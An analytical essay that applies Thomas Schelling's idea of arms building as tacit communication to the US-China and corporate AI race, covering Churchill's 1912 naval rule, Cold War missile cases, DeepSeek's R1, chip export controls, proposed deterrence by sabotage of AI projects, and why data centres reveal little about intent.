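# Schelling's "dialogue of competitive armament" and the AI race

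## Schelling's account of arms building as communication

The "dialogue of competitive armament" is the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 idea that rivals who build weapons are also communicating. In his account, each side learns from the other's programme how much more to expect and plans its own forces accordingly. Schelling had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. The question now is whether the same thing happens in artificial intelligence, where governments and companies watch one another buy chips, build data centres and train models.

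Schelling (1966) devoted the last chapter of *Arms and Influence*, a book about bargaining, to the idea of arms building as communication. He argued in the book that states use military power mostly to influence one another. An army can seize a province, but the power to hurt gains nothing directly. It works only if the victim sees the harm coming and can avoid it by giving way, so Schelling called it "bargaining power".

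### Plans and purposes

Chapter 7 (pages 260 to 286) begins with the hot line, the teletype link that Washington and Moscow had installed for emergencies. Schelling thought it was a good idea but a minor one. He wrote on page 264 that the two governments communicated far more through the arms dialogue, a continuous process in which each interpreted the other's intentions about the arms race and conveyed its own, sometimes unintentionally. For example, American officials formally proposed a ban on weapons in orbit, but a Soviet reader of newspapers and congressional hearings could also learn that Washington did not intend to put nuclear weapons in space, hoped Moscow would not, and would react strongly if it did. When both governments sponsored a United Nations resolution on the subject in 1963, they seemed to Schelling to be acknowledging an understanding they already had.

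The method is tacit bargaining, which means influencing a rival's choices through actions and overheard statements, without a negotiated agreement. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) gave the example of the pause in nuclear testing then in force, which was not based on a signed agreement. Each side held off partly because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Schelling thought the same expectation is the main reason countries comply with signed treaties.

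A country can send two kinds of message by building arms, though Schelling did not name them separately. It can communicate its plans, by showing that it will build more if its rival does, or its purpose, by showing whether it means to use the arms against that rival. Almost everything in chapter 7 is about plans, and a story near its beginning suggests why. Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, described a Greek army leaving Persia, watched by a Persian escort. The Greek commander asked for a meeting and assured the Persians that his men intended no harm. The Persians used the meeting to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling concluded that the Greeks had been wrong to think that only trust could take the danger out of distrust. Believing a message about plans requires much less trust. A Soviet planner who was sure the Americans were hostile could still believe they would match a new missile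 programme, and his certainty about their hostility probably made him readier to believe it.

Purpose still matters in Schelling's account. In the 1960 essay he imagined the United States shifting its missiles to submarines, because submarines can survive a surprise attack and so need not fire in haste. If the Russians saw the submarines but missed the motive, they would not know what the United States hoped for in return. He argued that countries can agree on a treaty's wording while doubting each other's motives, but tacit bargaining has no wording to rely on.

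### How one side's programme moves the other's

A country communicates its plans most plainly by publishing numbers. Schelling observed (p. 271) that when the US Secretary of Defense announced how many missiles, submarines and long-range bombers the country would have in successive years, he was also giving Soviet planners a guideline. The Soviets could influence American plans too. Their leaders had probably learned that the easiest way to help Americans who wanted to double the US missile force was to enlarge the Soviet one, or to seem about to.

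Weapons take years to develop and buy, so in the short run each side does best to treat the other's programme as settled and estimate it. Schelling thought that within a year or two either side could provoke the other into building more, but he doubted that either would cut back much because of recent events.

Over a decade, planners have to account for feedback, because each side's programme responds to the other's. Suppose the United States orders missiles in year one, and the Soviet Union responds by ordering more of its own by year four. When American planners size their next force against those Soviet missiles in year eight, they are reacting indirectly to their own earlier decision. Schelling wrote that Soviet leaders should have realized in 1957 that their military needs in the mid-1960s would depend to an appreciable extent on what they built, and what they boasted of, in the late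 1950s.

Neither government ran this loop by cool calculation. On pages 275 and 276 Schelling listed five ways in which one side's programme provokes the other:

1. Imitation. People assume that an enemy who is making progress in some direction must know what he is doing, and want at least equal progress there. Schelling called this a hunch, though possibly a good one.
2. Reminder. The enemy's work draws attention to something planners had overlooked or neglected.
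3. Proof that something can be done. The American bombs of 1945 showed the Soviet Union, and everyone else, that an aircraft could carry a working nuclear weapon.
4. Disputes between services. A Soviet advance hands a strong argument to whichever American service or command wants money for the same thing.
5. Domestic politics. Congressmen and newspapers respond to a Soviet achievement that makes American performance look poor.

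In a footnote, Schelling added fashion as another influence on arms building. His example was scientists who had shown no interest in very large bombs but discovered interesting things about them soon after the Soviet Union tested a sixty-megaton bomb in 1961.

Schelling stressed that beliefs formed on incomplete evidence motivate these reactions, whether or not the beliefs are true. He drew on *Arms Races*, a study of thirteen races by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), which gives examples of such mistaken beliefs. In 1909 the British government authorized four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of building faster than it had announced. In 1914 Germany estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than its own, while France estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than its own.

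Schelling saw no reason to think Soviet officials were any more rational. He supposed that they too had budget inertia, quarrelling military services and bad information. Halpern's CIA study, *Khrushchev's Role in the Current Controversy Over Soviet Defense Policy*, gives this some support. Halpern judged that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had helped the advocates of higher defence spending in Moscow.

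### The Cold War cases

The reaction is easiest to see in the case of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet launch in 1957 fed an American belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The gap proved short-lived, but the belief had already spurred American research and purchases, which were far from reversed when it faded. Schelling doubted that the Soviet Union had gained on balance, because it won some prestige but then faced a stronger American force.

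Missile defence is a subtler and weaker case. In the early 1960s Soviet leaders announced that they had solved the technical problems of shooting down missiles. American officials were saying publicly that such defences were not yet worth buying, but many of them also said that the United States could not let the Soviet Union be the only one with a large system. A careful Soviet reader could conclude that the American decision was close, and that a big Soviet programme would lead the United States to build its own. Soviet leaders then "seemed to quiet down somewhat", Schelling wrote (p. 268). If they had drawn that conclusion, Washington had deterred a weapons programme much as a state deters an invasion, and probably without intending to. Schelling offered no Soviet testimony for this, only a change of tone between two editions of an official Soviet book on strategy. The case fits the warning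 in his preface that he used history "usually as illustration, not evidence".

The third case is the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to end Western rights in the city. Schelling wrote on page 270 that President Kennedy used a rise in the defence budget virtually for display, and that Khrushchev announced increases of his own so promptly that the exchange looked like "negotiation in pantomime". Khrushchev could not or would not make clear what the money was for, which Schelling took as confirmation that the increases were themselves the negotiation.

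Documents from that summer complicate his order of events, because they place Khrushchev's increase between two that Kennedy proposed. Khrushchev announced his increase, of 3.144 billion roubles, on 8 July. According to a review that the CIA (1961) circulated that week, he presented it as an answer to Western measures and cited a $3.5 billion increase that Kennedy had already proposed. About two days later Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, put the Soviet rise at 35% and said it called for another look at American defences, as film in Footage Farm's *Secretary of Defense McNamara Press Conference* (1961) shows. On 25 July, in *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, Kennedy (1961) listed the Soviet budget among the reasons for his own decisions and asked Congress for a further $3.247 billion, according to the extract published by Alpha History.

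The corrected sequence fits the idea of a dialogue better than Schelling's version did, since each leader named the other's budget as a reason for his own. But this does not prove that they were responding to each other, because a leader who wants more weapons anyway has reason to blame his rival. Khrushchev himself had joked in 1960, after an American alert, that Washington was probably softening up its taxpayers. Later scholars have also doubted how much the superpowers were reacting to each other.

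The same exchange also shows how the two messages can merge, because Khrushchev took Kennedy's announcement of what he would build as a statement of what it was for. Two days after Kennedy's speech, according to the UMD Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that the president had presented an ultimatum to accept American terms or face war.

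### Churchill's rule of 1912

Schelling's clearest example of a message about plans dates from 1912, half a century before he wrote. Winston Churchill was then First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the British navy, and Germany was about to enlarge its battleship programme. Churchill declared that Britain would build 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany as long as Germany kept to its declared programme, and two for every one that Germany added to it. Dreadnoughts were big-gun battleships, then the usual measure of naval strength.

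For example, if Germany declares ten ships and builds ten, Britain builds 16, and Germany is six behind. If Germany declares ten but builds twelve, Britain builds 20, adding two ships for each extra German one, and Germany is eight behind. In general, if Germany declares *D* ships and adds *x*, Britain builds 1.6*D* + 2*x*, and the German deficit is 0.6*D* + *x*. Every extra German ship therefore leaves Germany one ship further behind. If Britain built 16 regardless, two extra German ships would cut the deficit from six to four. The rule removes Germany's incentive to add ships, provided that Berlin hears of it in time and believes it.

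Churchill made sure that Germany heard the policy. The Cabinet sent a minister to Berlin, and Churchill explained the policy to the House of Commons on 18 March 1912. The parliamentary record, Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* (1912), shows that he also made an offer that Schelling's account leaves out. Britain would match German cuts as well as German increases. For 1913 he expected Germany to lay down three large ships and Britain five, and he suggested that both countries take a "holiday" and build none. Germany would thereby eliminate five British ships, more than he expected it could hope to in a brilliant naval action. He told the House that all this could happen "without diplomatic negotiation, without any bargaining", and he did not ask for trust. Schelling noted that Churchill expected the Germans to be amenable if they really did not want war, so Churchill might also have learned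 something about their purpose from their answer to a message about plans.

Schelling concluded that "nothing was lost by trying" (p. 280), and the record supports little more than that. Germany went ahead with its extra ships. In March, The Spectator (1913) described a British programme revised to meet them, so Britain had to carry out its threat. Yet the race did slacken. Huntington found that relations improved after 1912 without a formal agreement, and that even Admiral Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet, accepted the ratio of 16 to 10. Churchill's rule may have helped persuade him, but Germany was also turning back to its army and to a land race with France, which would have drawn money from the fleet anyway.

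No American government had issued anything like Churchill's rule. The Defense Department never announced a missile total that would rise or fall by so many hundreds depending on the Soviet count. Schelling conceded on page 273 that any bargaining over force levels between Washington and Moscow was inarticulate, "probably only semiconscious", and had no commitments behind it, and he wanted Washington to bargain deliberately.

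### Managing the race

Schelling wanted Washington to persuade Soviet leaders that they could not win the race, so that they would settle for a smaller force than America's. Huntington had found that the challenger demanded parity or superiority in nine races out of ten, which made this outcome seem unlikely. Schelling replied that most of those races came before nuclear weapons. An army weaker than its neighbour's risks defeat, but a nuclear force only needs to be able to retaliate, which a state can do with fewer missiles than its rival has.

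In this sort of bargaining, the offer "we won't if you don't" has little influence on a rival without the threat "and we will if you do". Negotiators may think it impolite to threaten a faster arms race, but the prospect of one is the rival's reason to agree to anything. Schelling even suggested on page 281 that it could be wise to plan and announce a response somewhat larger than the Soviet buildup called for. Churchill's two-for-one was a response of this kind.

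Schelling pointed out that inspection, usually discussed as a problem for disarmament treaties, matters even without one, because a government choosing between 500 and 5,000 missiles needs to know what the other side is building. In the 1960 essay's example, each side feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest level if they know the true numbers, but otherwise no level seems safe. Overestimation also hurts the side being overestimated, which must then keep up with a force built to match missiles it never had. Schelling inferred that Moscow might prefer Washington to know the truth. The difficulty was supplying convincing evidence without showing American targeters where the missiles were.

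Some improvements in a rival's forces, such as better safeguards against false alarms or unauthorized launches, are welcome because they harm neither side. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, Schelling (1967) even said that a state might buy such equipment for an enemy that could not provide it. He also worked out how one side's weapons can influence the other's spending. In his example, a rival wants fifty missiles to survive an attack. It can buy 100 partly protected missiles at a notional $1 each and expect to lose half, or fifty fully protected ones at $2.20 each. It chooses the first option, which costs $100 rather than $110. If its opponent then acquires a device that would destroy three-quarters of the partly protected missiles, the rival would need 200 of them, at $200, so it switches to the fully protected kind. It can still retaliate with fifty missiles, but the number it could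 launch in a surprise attack has dropped from 100 to fifty.

A small change in prices undoes this result. If the rival can also buy, for 53 cents, a cruder missile that is three-quarters vulnerable from the start, he buys 200 of them for $106 and doubles his capacity for surprise attack. So anyone who hopes to shape a rival's programme has to know a good deal about the rival's options.

Schelling's last piece of advice for communicating with an enemy was to "speak seriously to some serious audience and let him overhear" rather than address him directly (p. 286). Churchill had done this in the Commons. Khrushchev did it in July 1961, when he announced his budget to graduating officers. In his notes for the speech, he called for a show of strength made "indirectly, not crudely" (Khrushchev 1961, *Summary of N.S. Khrushchev's Speech to Graduates of the USSR Defensive Forces*).

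The other half of the advice was to listen, and Schelling's example was *Military Strategy*, the official Soviet book whose change of tone he had noticed. Two American translations appeared quickly, and officials, scholars and columnists read them closely. The Soviet authors found that they had a foreign audience, and in their second edition they answered American commentators and softened some of their claims. Four of them also published an article denying that they had ever said a limited war would inevitably grow into a general one. As proof, they quoted a passage from their book but left out the word "inevitable".

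## The case that AI rivals already answer each other's buildups

Governments in Washington and Beijing can assume that rivals read their AI strategies, as can companies that announce data centres. It is therefore easy to show that AI programmes signal plans to rivals, but much harder to show that a government or company changed its own plans because of what a rival built or announced. Officials and executives often cite a rival as their reason for spending, but they may have wanted to spend the money anyway, as Kennedy and Khrushchev may have in 1961.

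Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Writers on these races rarely cite Schelling's chapter, and the participants have not described themselves in terms of his five channels, so matching AI events to those channels is an interpretation.

### The argument that talk of a race produces one

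Several critics of American policy think the United States is provoking the Chinese programme it claims to be answering. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that us-versus-them language wins government support for AI at home but also gives China an incentive to join a race. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, replied that such a programme could "trigger the very arms race they were claiming to respond to". He pointed out that the Soviet Union built its own bomb after the original Manhattan Project.

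Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing now, but think it "may feel compelled to do so" if the American story takes hold. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), thought the prophecy was already fulfilling itself. He described each side as fearing that the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to get its way against all others and keep doing so.

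These are mostly predictions, and the evidence from China is mixed. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. Beijing has also not made a concerted effort to centralize compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models), which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. American officials and companies have talked of a race since 2017, so if Beijing was responding to them, it took a long time to do so in kind. It is now spending more. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, reports an $8 billion Chinese investment fund in 2025 and a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. The essay's only evidence that American spending prompted the larger plan is that the plan came afterwards.

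Advocates of racing more often reply that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, American restraint would gain nothing, and American building provokes no Chinese buildup that would not have happened anyway. Neither camp can test its claim without knowing how Beijing makes these decisions. The influence of Chinese programmes on American ones is much easier to trace, because Americans argue about it in public.

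### DeepSeek as Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Within a week the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and many others took up the comparison. The comparison fits one of Schelling's channels well, since R1 proved that something could be done. As Triolo noted in The Cairo Review, DeepSeek had built an advanced model despite American controls on the chips China could buy.

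The American reaction to R1 is harder to identify than the reaction to Sputnik. On the day R1 appeared, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later cited R1 to defend that decision. He said R1 "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that hamstrung American companies, as Transformer reported. But R1 cannot have caused the repeal, which Trump had promised during his campaign and signed on his first day in office.

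Other Americans drew a different lesson from the same model. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies developing the most capable AI models. In May 2025 he said that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that it was not a threat, but that it might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute. That was an argument for keeping the chip controls. Opponents of regulation and supporters of export controls both used R1 to argue for what they already wanted, as the military services did with Soviet advances in the disputes Schelling described.

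### China as an argument in Washington

Americans had been citing China this way for years. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer. This looks like the reminder on Schelling's list. The same year Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Claims of a missile gap had influenced Americans in much the same way.

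In disputes over AI spending, companies have taken on a role that Schelling gave to the military services. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defence contract in the same period. This is consistent with Chinese progress leading the United States to spend more, though the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI and contractors had their own reasons to sell it.

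The argument that regulation would help China win the AI race has had mixed success. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission to the White House that spring, in support of requests on subjects as different as data centres and copyright.

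The CSIS essay comes closest to recommending what Schelling called imitation. It describes how Beijing supports chip makers, AI models and foreign data-centre projects together, and argues that Washington should coordinate its own agencies and companies to compete. That may be good advice, but it relies partly on a guess that Beijing's approach works.

Chinese officials may be making similar arguments among themselves. In July 2023 Beijing issued rules for generative AI that kept strict controls on content but dropped a draft requirement for a licence in advance. Abiri links such leniency to the contest with the United States, but acknowledges that outsiders must infer Chinese motives from public statements and successive drafts. Beijing might have made the same change simply because it wanted a bigger AI industry.

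### The plans of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most of the plan concerns American government and business, including fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, relayed by someone who doubts that rivalry is the right way to see AI. But it is unusually direct evidence for the arms dialogue, because a Chinese reader took a message from a document written for Americans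 and expected it to affect an argument inside China. Schelling described the same kind of influence in the other direction, with Soviet announcements strengthening one side of an American dispute.

Three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan at the conference and proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. The Chinese plan concerned global governance, so its intended readers were foreign governments. Li warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, a warning Americans could easily take as a reply to talk of dominance.

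Beijing was less likely to be replying to Washington than the dates suggest. It had arranged the conference well in advance, and its officials could hardly have drafted the plan in three days. China had already made the complaint in July 2023, when its ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, according to Abiri. Li would have made the speech anyway, though Washington's wording may have given him a better occasion for it.

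### Chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls fit poorly with the arms dialogue because they are mainly meant to stop a rival from building. Churchill's rule left Germany free to build, and he did not try to cut off its steel supply.

A government that tells a rival its plans normally attaches a condition, and Washington did not attach an obvious one. People around President Biden told reporters that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us", in a passage that Transformer quotes. It is not clear that any amount of Chinese restraint would have led them to lift the controls, which suggests that the policy was mostly meant to hold China back rather than to send it a message.

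China still responded, and by May 2025 it had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, the metals that many electronics and car makers depend on. Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, counts this as retaliation for the chip controls. Tariffs were also a grievance that spring, so the chip controls don't fully explain the restrictions. Meanwhile, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was trying to rebuild the supply chain for advanced chips inside China.

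In April 2025, Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. On the 25th of that month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master high-end chips and basic software. Only the timing links the two events, and Xi had called for control of "core AI technologies" as early as 2018. The controls probably made an existing Chinese ambition more urgent.

Some American officials now take this feedback into account. Sacks has argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own. Schelling wanted this kind of reasoning from Washington, since it treats the rival's future programme as partly a result of American choices. But the argument may still be wrong, because if Beijing is determined to make its own chips, selling it American ones helps Chinese labs in the meantime without discouraging that effort.

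The controls may also have changed what China builds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because of limits on their industry. Washington does not seem to have expected a model like R1. Schelling's 1967 example of the two kinds of missile fits this shift better than Churchill's rule, because there too making one option less attractive pushed the rival towards another.

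The policy has been a confusing signal. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier rules, and Washington then blocked it. The administration later let Nvidia ship the more powerful H200 to China with conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite that decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race.

### Threats against the buildup itself

Churchill threatened to outbuild Germany, but Schelling pointed out that a state could also threaten to attack a rival's arms programme. Schelling wrote that, at least in principle, an arms buildup with hostile intent "might be met with a military ..." (p. 268). The United States had used military threats to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and he wondered whether a crash missile programme inside the Soviet Union might justify similar threats.

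In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang of Scale AI applied this idea to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every field that matters strategically. (That January, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.) They argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build one alone, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres or power supplies. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and said that it was already the default and that governments should make it more stable.

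Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and gives his own odds for each, taking the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%).
- Given that, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

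Multiplying the three gives roughly 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they are useful for showing how much has to go right.

A threat of sabotage is a blunter message about plans than Churchill's, but it is hard to define what would trigger the sabotage. American spy planes could photograph missiles in Cuba, whereas a company can add computing power gradually, without ever taking a step that plainly calls for an attack. Delaney answers that China need not announce a line in advance. It could begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, and Washington would learn from them where the line was. This tacit bargaining would be especially dangerous, because the Americans might read the early attacks as the start of a war.

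Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless, and they suspect that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They make an exception for a visible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, since the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic, arguing that even a high chance of catastrophe will not stop leaders who believe that losing the race means losing their sovereignty. I think the case for deterrence is weakest at an earlier step. The threat can deter only if Washington believes that Beijing already takes superintelligence seriously, and China's published plans give Washington little reason to believe that.

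### Company announcements as force goals

AI companies publish force goals more freely than the Pentagon did in Schelling's day, partly because they also want to impress investors and customers. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that Meta was building a data centre of more than two gigawatts, would spend $60–65 billion that year, and would end the year with over 1.3 million AI chips. He also predicted that Meta's next model, Llama 4, would be the best available.

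Timing is the only evidence that Zuckerberg's announcement was an answer to Stargate. He did not mention the project, and a company does not settle a budget of that size in three days. He may have timed the announcement in response to OpenAI without changing any of the numbers.

The exchange between DeepSeek and OpenAI that same month is better evidence, because Altman named both the rival and the change of plan. On 27 January he publicly praised R1 and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Even here, the effect on OpenAI's releases is unclear. OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would be ready in a couple of weeks.

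A company can bring forward the release of a finished model within days, but a data centre takes years to plan and build, as a missile force did. Schelling's advice to treat a rival's programme as settled in the short run therefore suits data centres much better than releases. Data centres are also easier to compare, because rivals can add up gigawatts and chips. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and a promise to have the best model gives a competitor no number to match.

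Zuckerberg and Altman told their rivals to expect more building, but neither stated a rule like Churchill's. Neither said how much more he would build if a rival built more, or offered to build less if the others did.

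## The case that AI buildups reveal little about intent

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, stated the idea of an arms dialogue much more strongly than Schelling had, saying that a nuclear buildup on one side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either side intended. Two years later George Rathjens, an MIT professor and former defence official, argued in Scientific American's *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure, and that each side's reactions were often premature or exaggerated. Sceptics have disputed this action–reaction view ever since, and their objections also bear on Schelling's looser claim.

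### The dispute over Soviet missiles

In the action–reaction view, a government that is unsure what its rival will build assumes the worst and builds against weapons that may never exist. The rival sees this buildup and responds by building the weapons the first government feared.

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, tested the first step of this spiral in two articles in 1974. He compared American officials' forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts tended to be too low, according to *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), a history from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. Overestimation therefore cannot have driven the spiral in those years. Wohlstetter added that a wrong forecast, high or low, need not lead to a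 bigger budget.

American spending in the following years also fits the theory badly. The defence budget fell by 38% in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its nuclear forces. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

Defenders of the action–reaction view reply that Wohlstetter counted the wrong things. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on each long-range missile and pulled well ahead of the Soviet Union in warheads. An article from the Arms Control Association points out that Wohlstetter left this out, and that the Johnson and Nixon administrations regularly overestimated Soviet multiple warheads and missile accuracy. It also says Wohlstetter wrote his articles to push the United States into a buildup.

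Some later intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). In the mid-1970s, the American land-based force had about 2,200 warheads, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. If the Soviet Union had started level with the United States and kept up that pace for ten years, it would have reached about 7,200, roughly half the projection. The missile gap was also an overestimate, and according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), it set patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War.

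American forecasters therefore guessed too high or too low, depending on the year and what they were counting. This rules out a spiral driven by overestimation alone, but it does not show that either side ignored the other.

Colin Gray, a strategist who co-founded the Virginia institute, doubted that "arms race" was a useful concept. In a 1982 essay, which the institute republished in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he called it "mainly metaphor". He thought it encouraged Americans to treat weapons as a system with its own dynamics, separate from the political quarrel behind them. Soviet forces followed the five-year cycle of the planned economy, so the Soviet war machine, he wrote, "lumbers rather than thrusts and parries".

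Gray did find some interaction. A large shift in American defence spending, like the one during the Korean War, eventually affected Soviet spending, and Soviet forces worked out tactical counters to particular American weapons. He saw much less sign that Moscow started or stopped major programmes in response to individual American ones.

### How much of Schelling's claim survives

Schelling's missile defence case falls in this middle range. He guessed that American hints had cooled Soviet interest in such defences, which would require Moscow to have weighed one American programme against one of its own. Gray's account makes that less likely, but he also described the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as Moscow's way of dealing with the American system. By that account, Soviet leaders did respond to a particular programme, though by signing a treaty.

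Schelling's general claim holds up better, because he never said that reactions were prompt, proportionate or well informed. Trachtenberg and his co-authors accept that the superpowers took account of each other, but deny that the United States led an arms spiral. They also found no evidence that American restraint brought Soviet restraint, though Schelling had not expected much from restraint alone.

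One of Trachtenberg and colleagues' examples even supports Schelling. Richard Perle, a defence official under President Reagan, told them that McNamara had helped fuel the Soviet buildup by stopping at 1,000 silos for Minuteman missiles, because the Soviets could then design a force against a known number. Perle meant this as a warning about restraint, but he was describing Soviet planners who used an American force goal as a guideline, as Schelling said they could. His account is still a former official's interpretation, and the book relies heavily on interviews with such officials, who had reason to deny that their own programmes provoked anyone.

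A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which the same book cites, concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built came mainly from the needs of its own arms industry. A message about plans could therefore influence which weapons Moscow built without much affecting how many. This distinction helps explain why the two sides of this dispute fail to address each other's arguments.

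### What a data centre tells a rival

The purpose of an AI buildup is harder to infer than that of a missile silo because AI has uses across the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. They accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, proposes the term "latent arms race" for competition over the resources that make weapons possible, such as chips, computing power and talent, and puts the AI contest mainly in that category.

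What a rival can observe matters more than the choice of label. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies, partly by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a weapon for taking down satellites. When the two uses look alike, a state can hide a military programme inside a civilian one, and it will also have trouble proving that a civilian programme is only civilian.

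The same cluster of chips in a data centre may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, so building one reveals little about intent. But Daley also notes that outsiders can find a large cluster and estimate its size, because it is a physical installation that draws a great deal of power and depends on a concentrated supply of chips.

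A rival can learn a fair amount about a company's plans from its data centres, but almost nothing about what the computing power is for. A Chinese analyst can estimate how many gigawatts an American company is adding, but cannot tell from the building whether the chips will be used to answer customers' questions or to plan cyberattacks. Even as evidence of plans, data centres are less exact than a count of dreadnoughts, because better algorithms let a company get more out of the same chips.

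### Companies that build for profit

The scale of AI investment may reveal little about state policy, since companies make most of it and hope to earn a return. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. That is over 400 times what the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024.

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American multinationals, describes Chinese labs as fighting one another to survive. Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to bring customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek did the same to attract researchers. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Graylin says that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before January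 2025. If he is right, Beijing was not sending a message with the release that Americans called a Sputnik moment.

Private ownership does not prove a civilian purpose, however. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, studied 338 suppliers of AI to the Chinese military and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. The Pentagon has given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Graylin concedes that Beijing can direct Chinese companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and has recently pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

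A rival may also ignore the difference between a company and its government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that foreign governments could believe American AI companies have close links to Washington even if they do not. They cite the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

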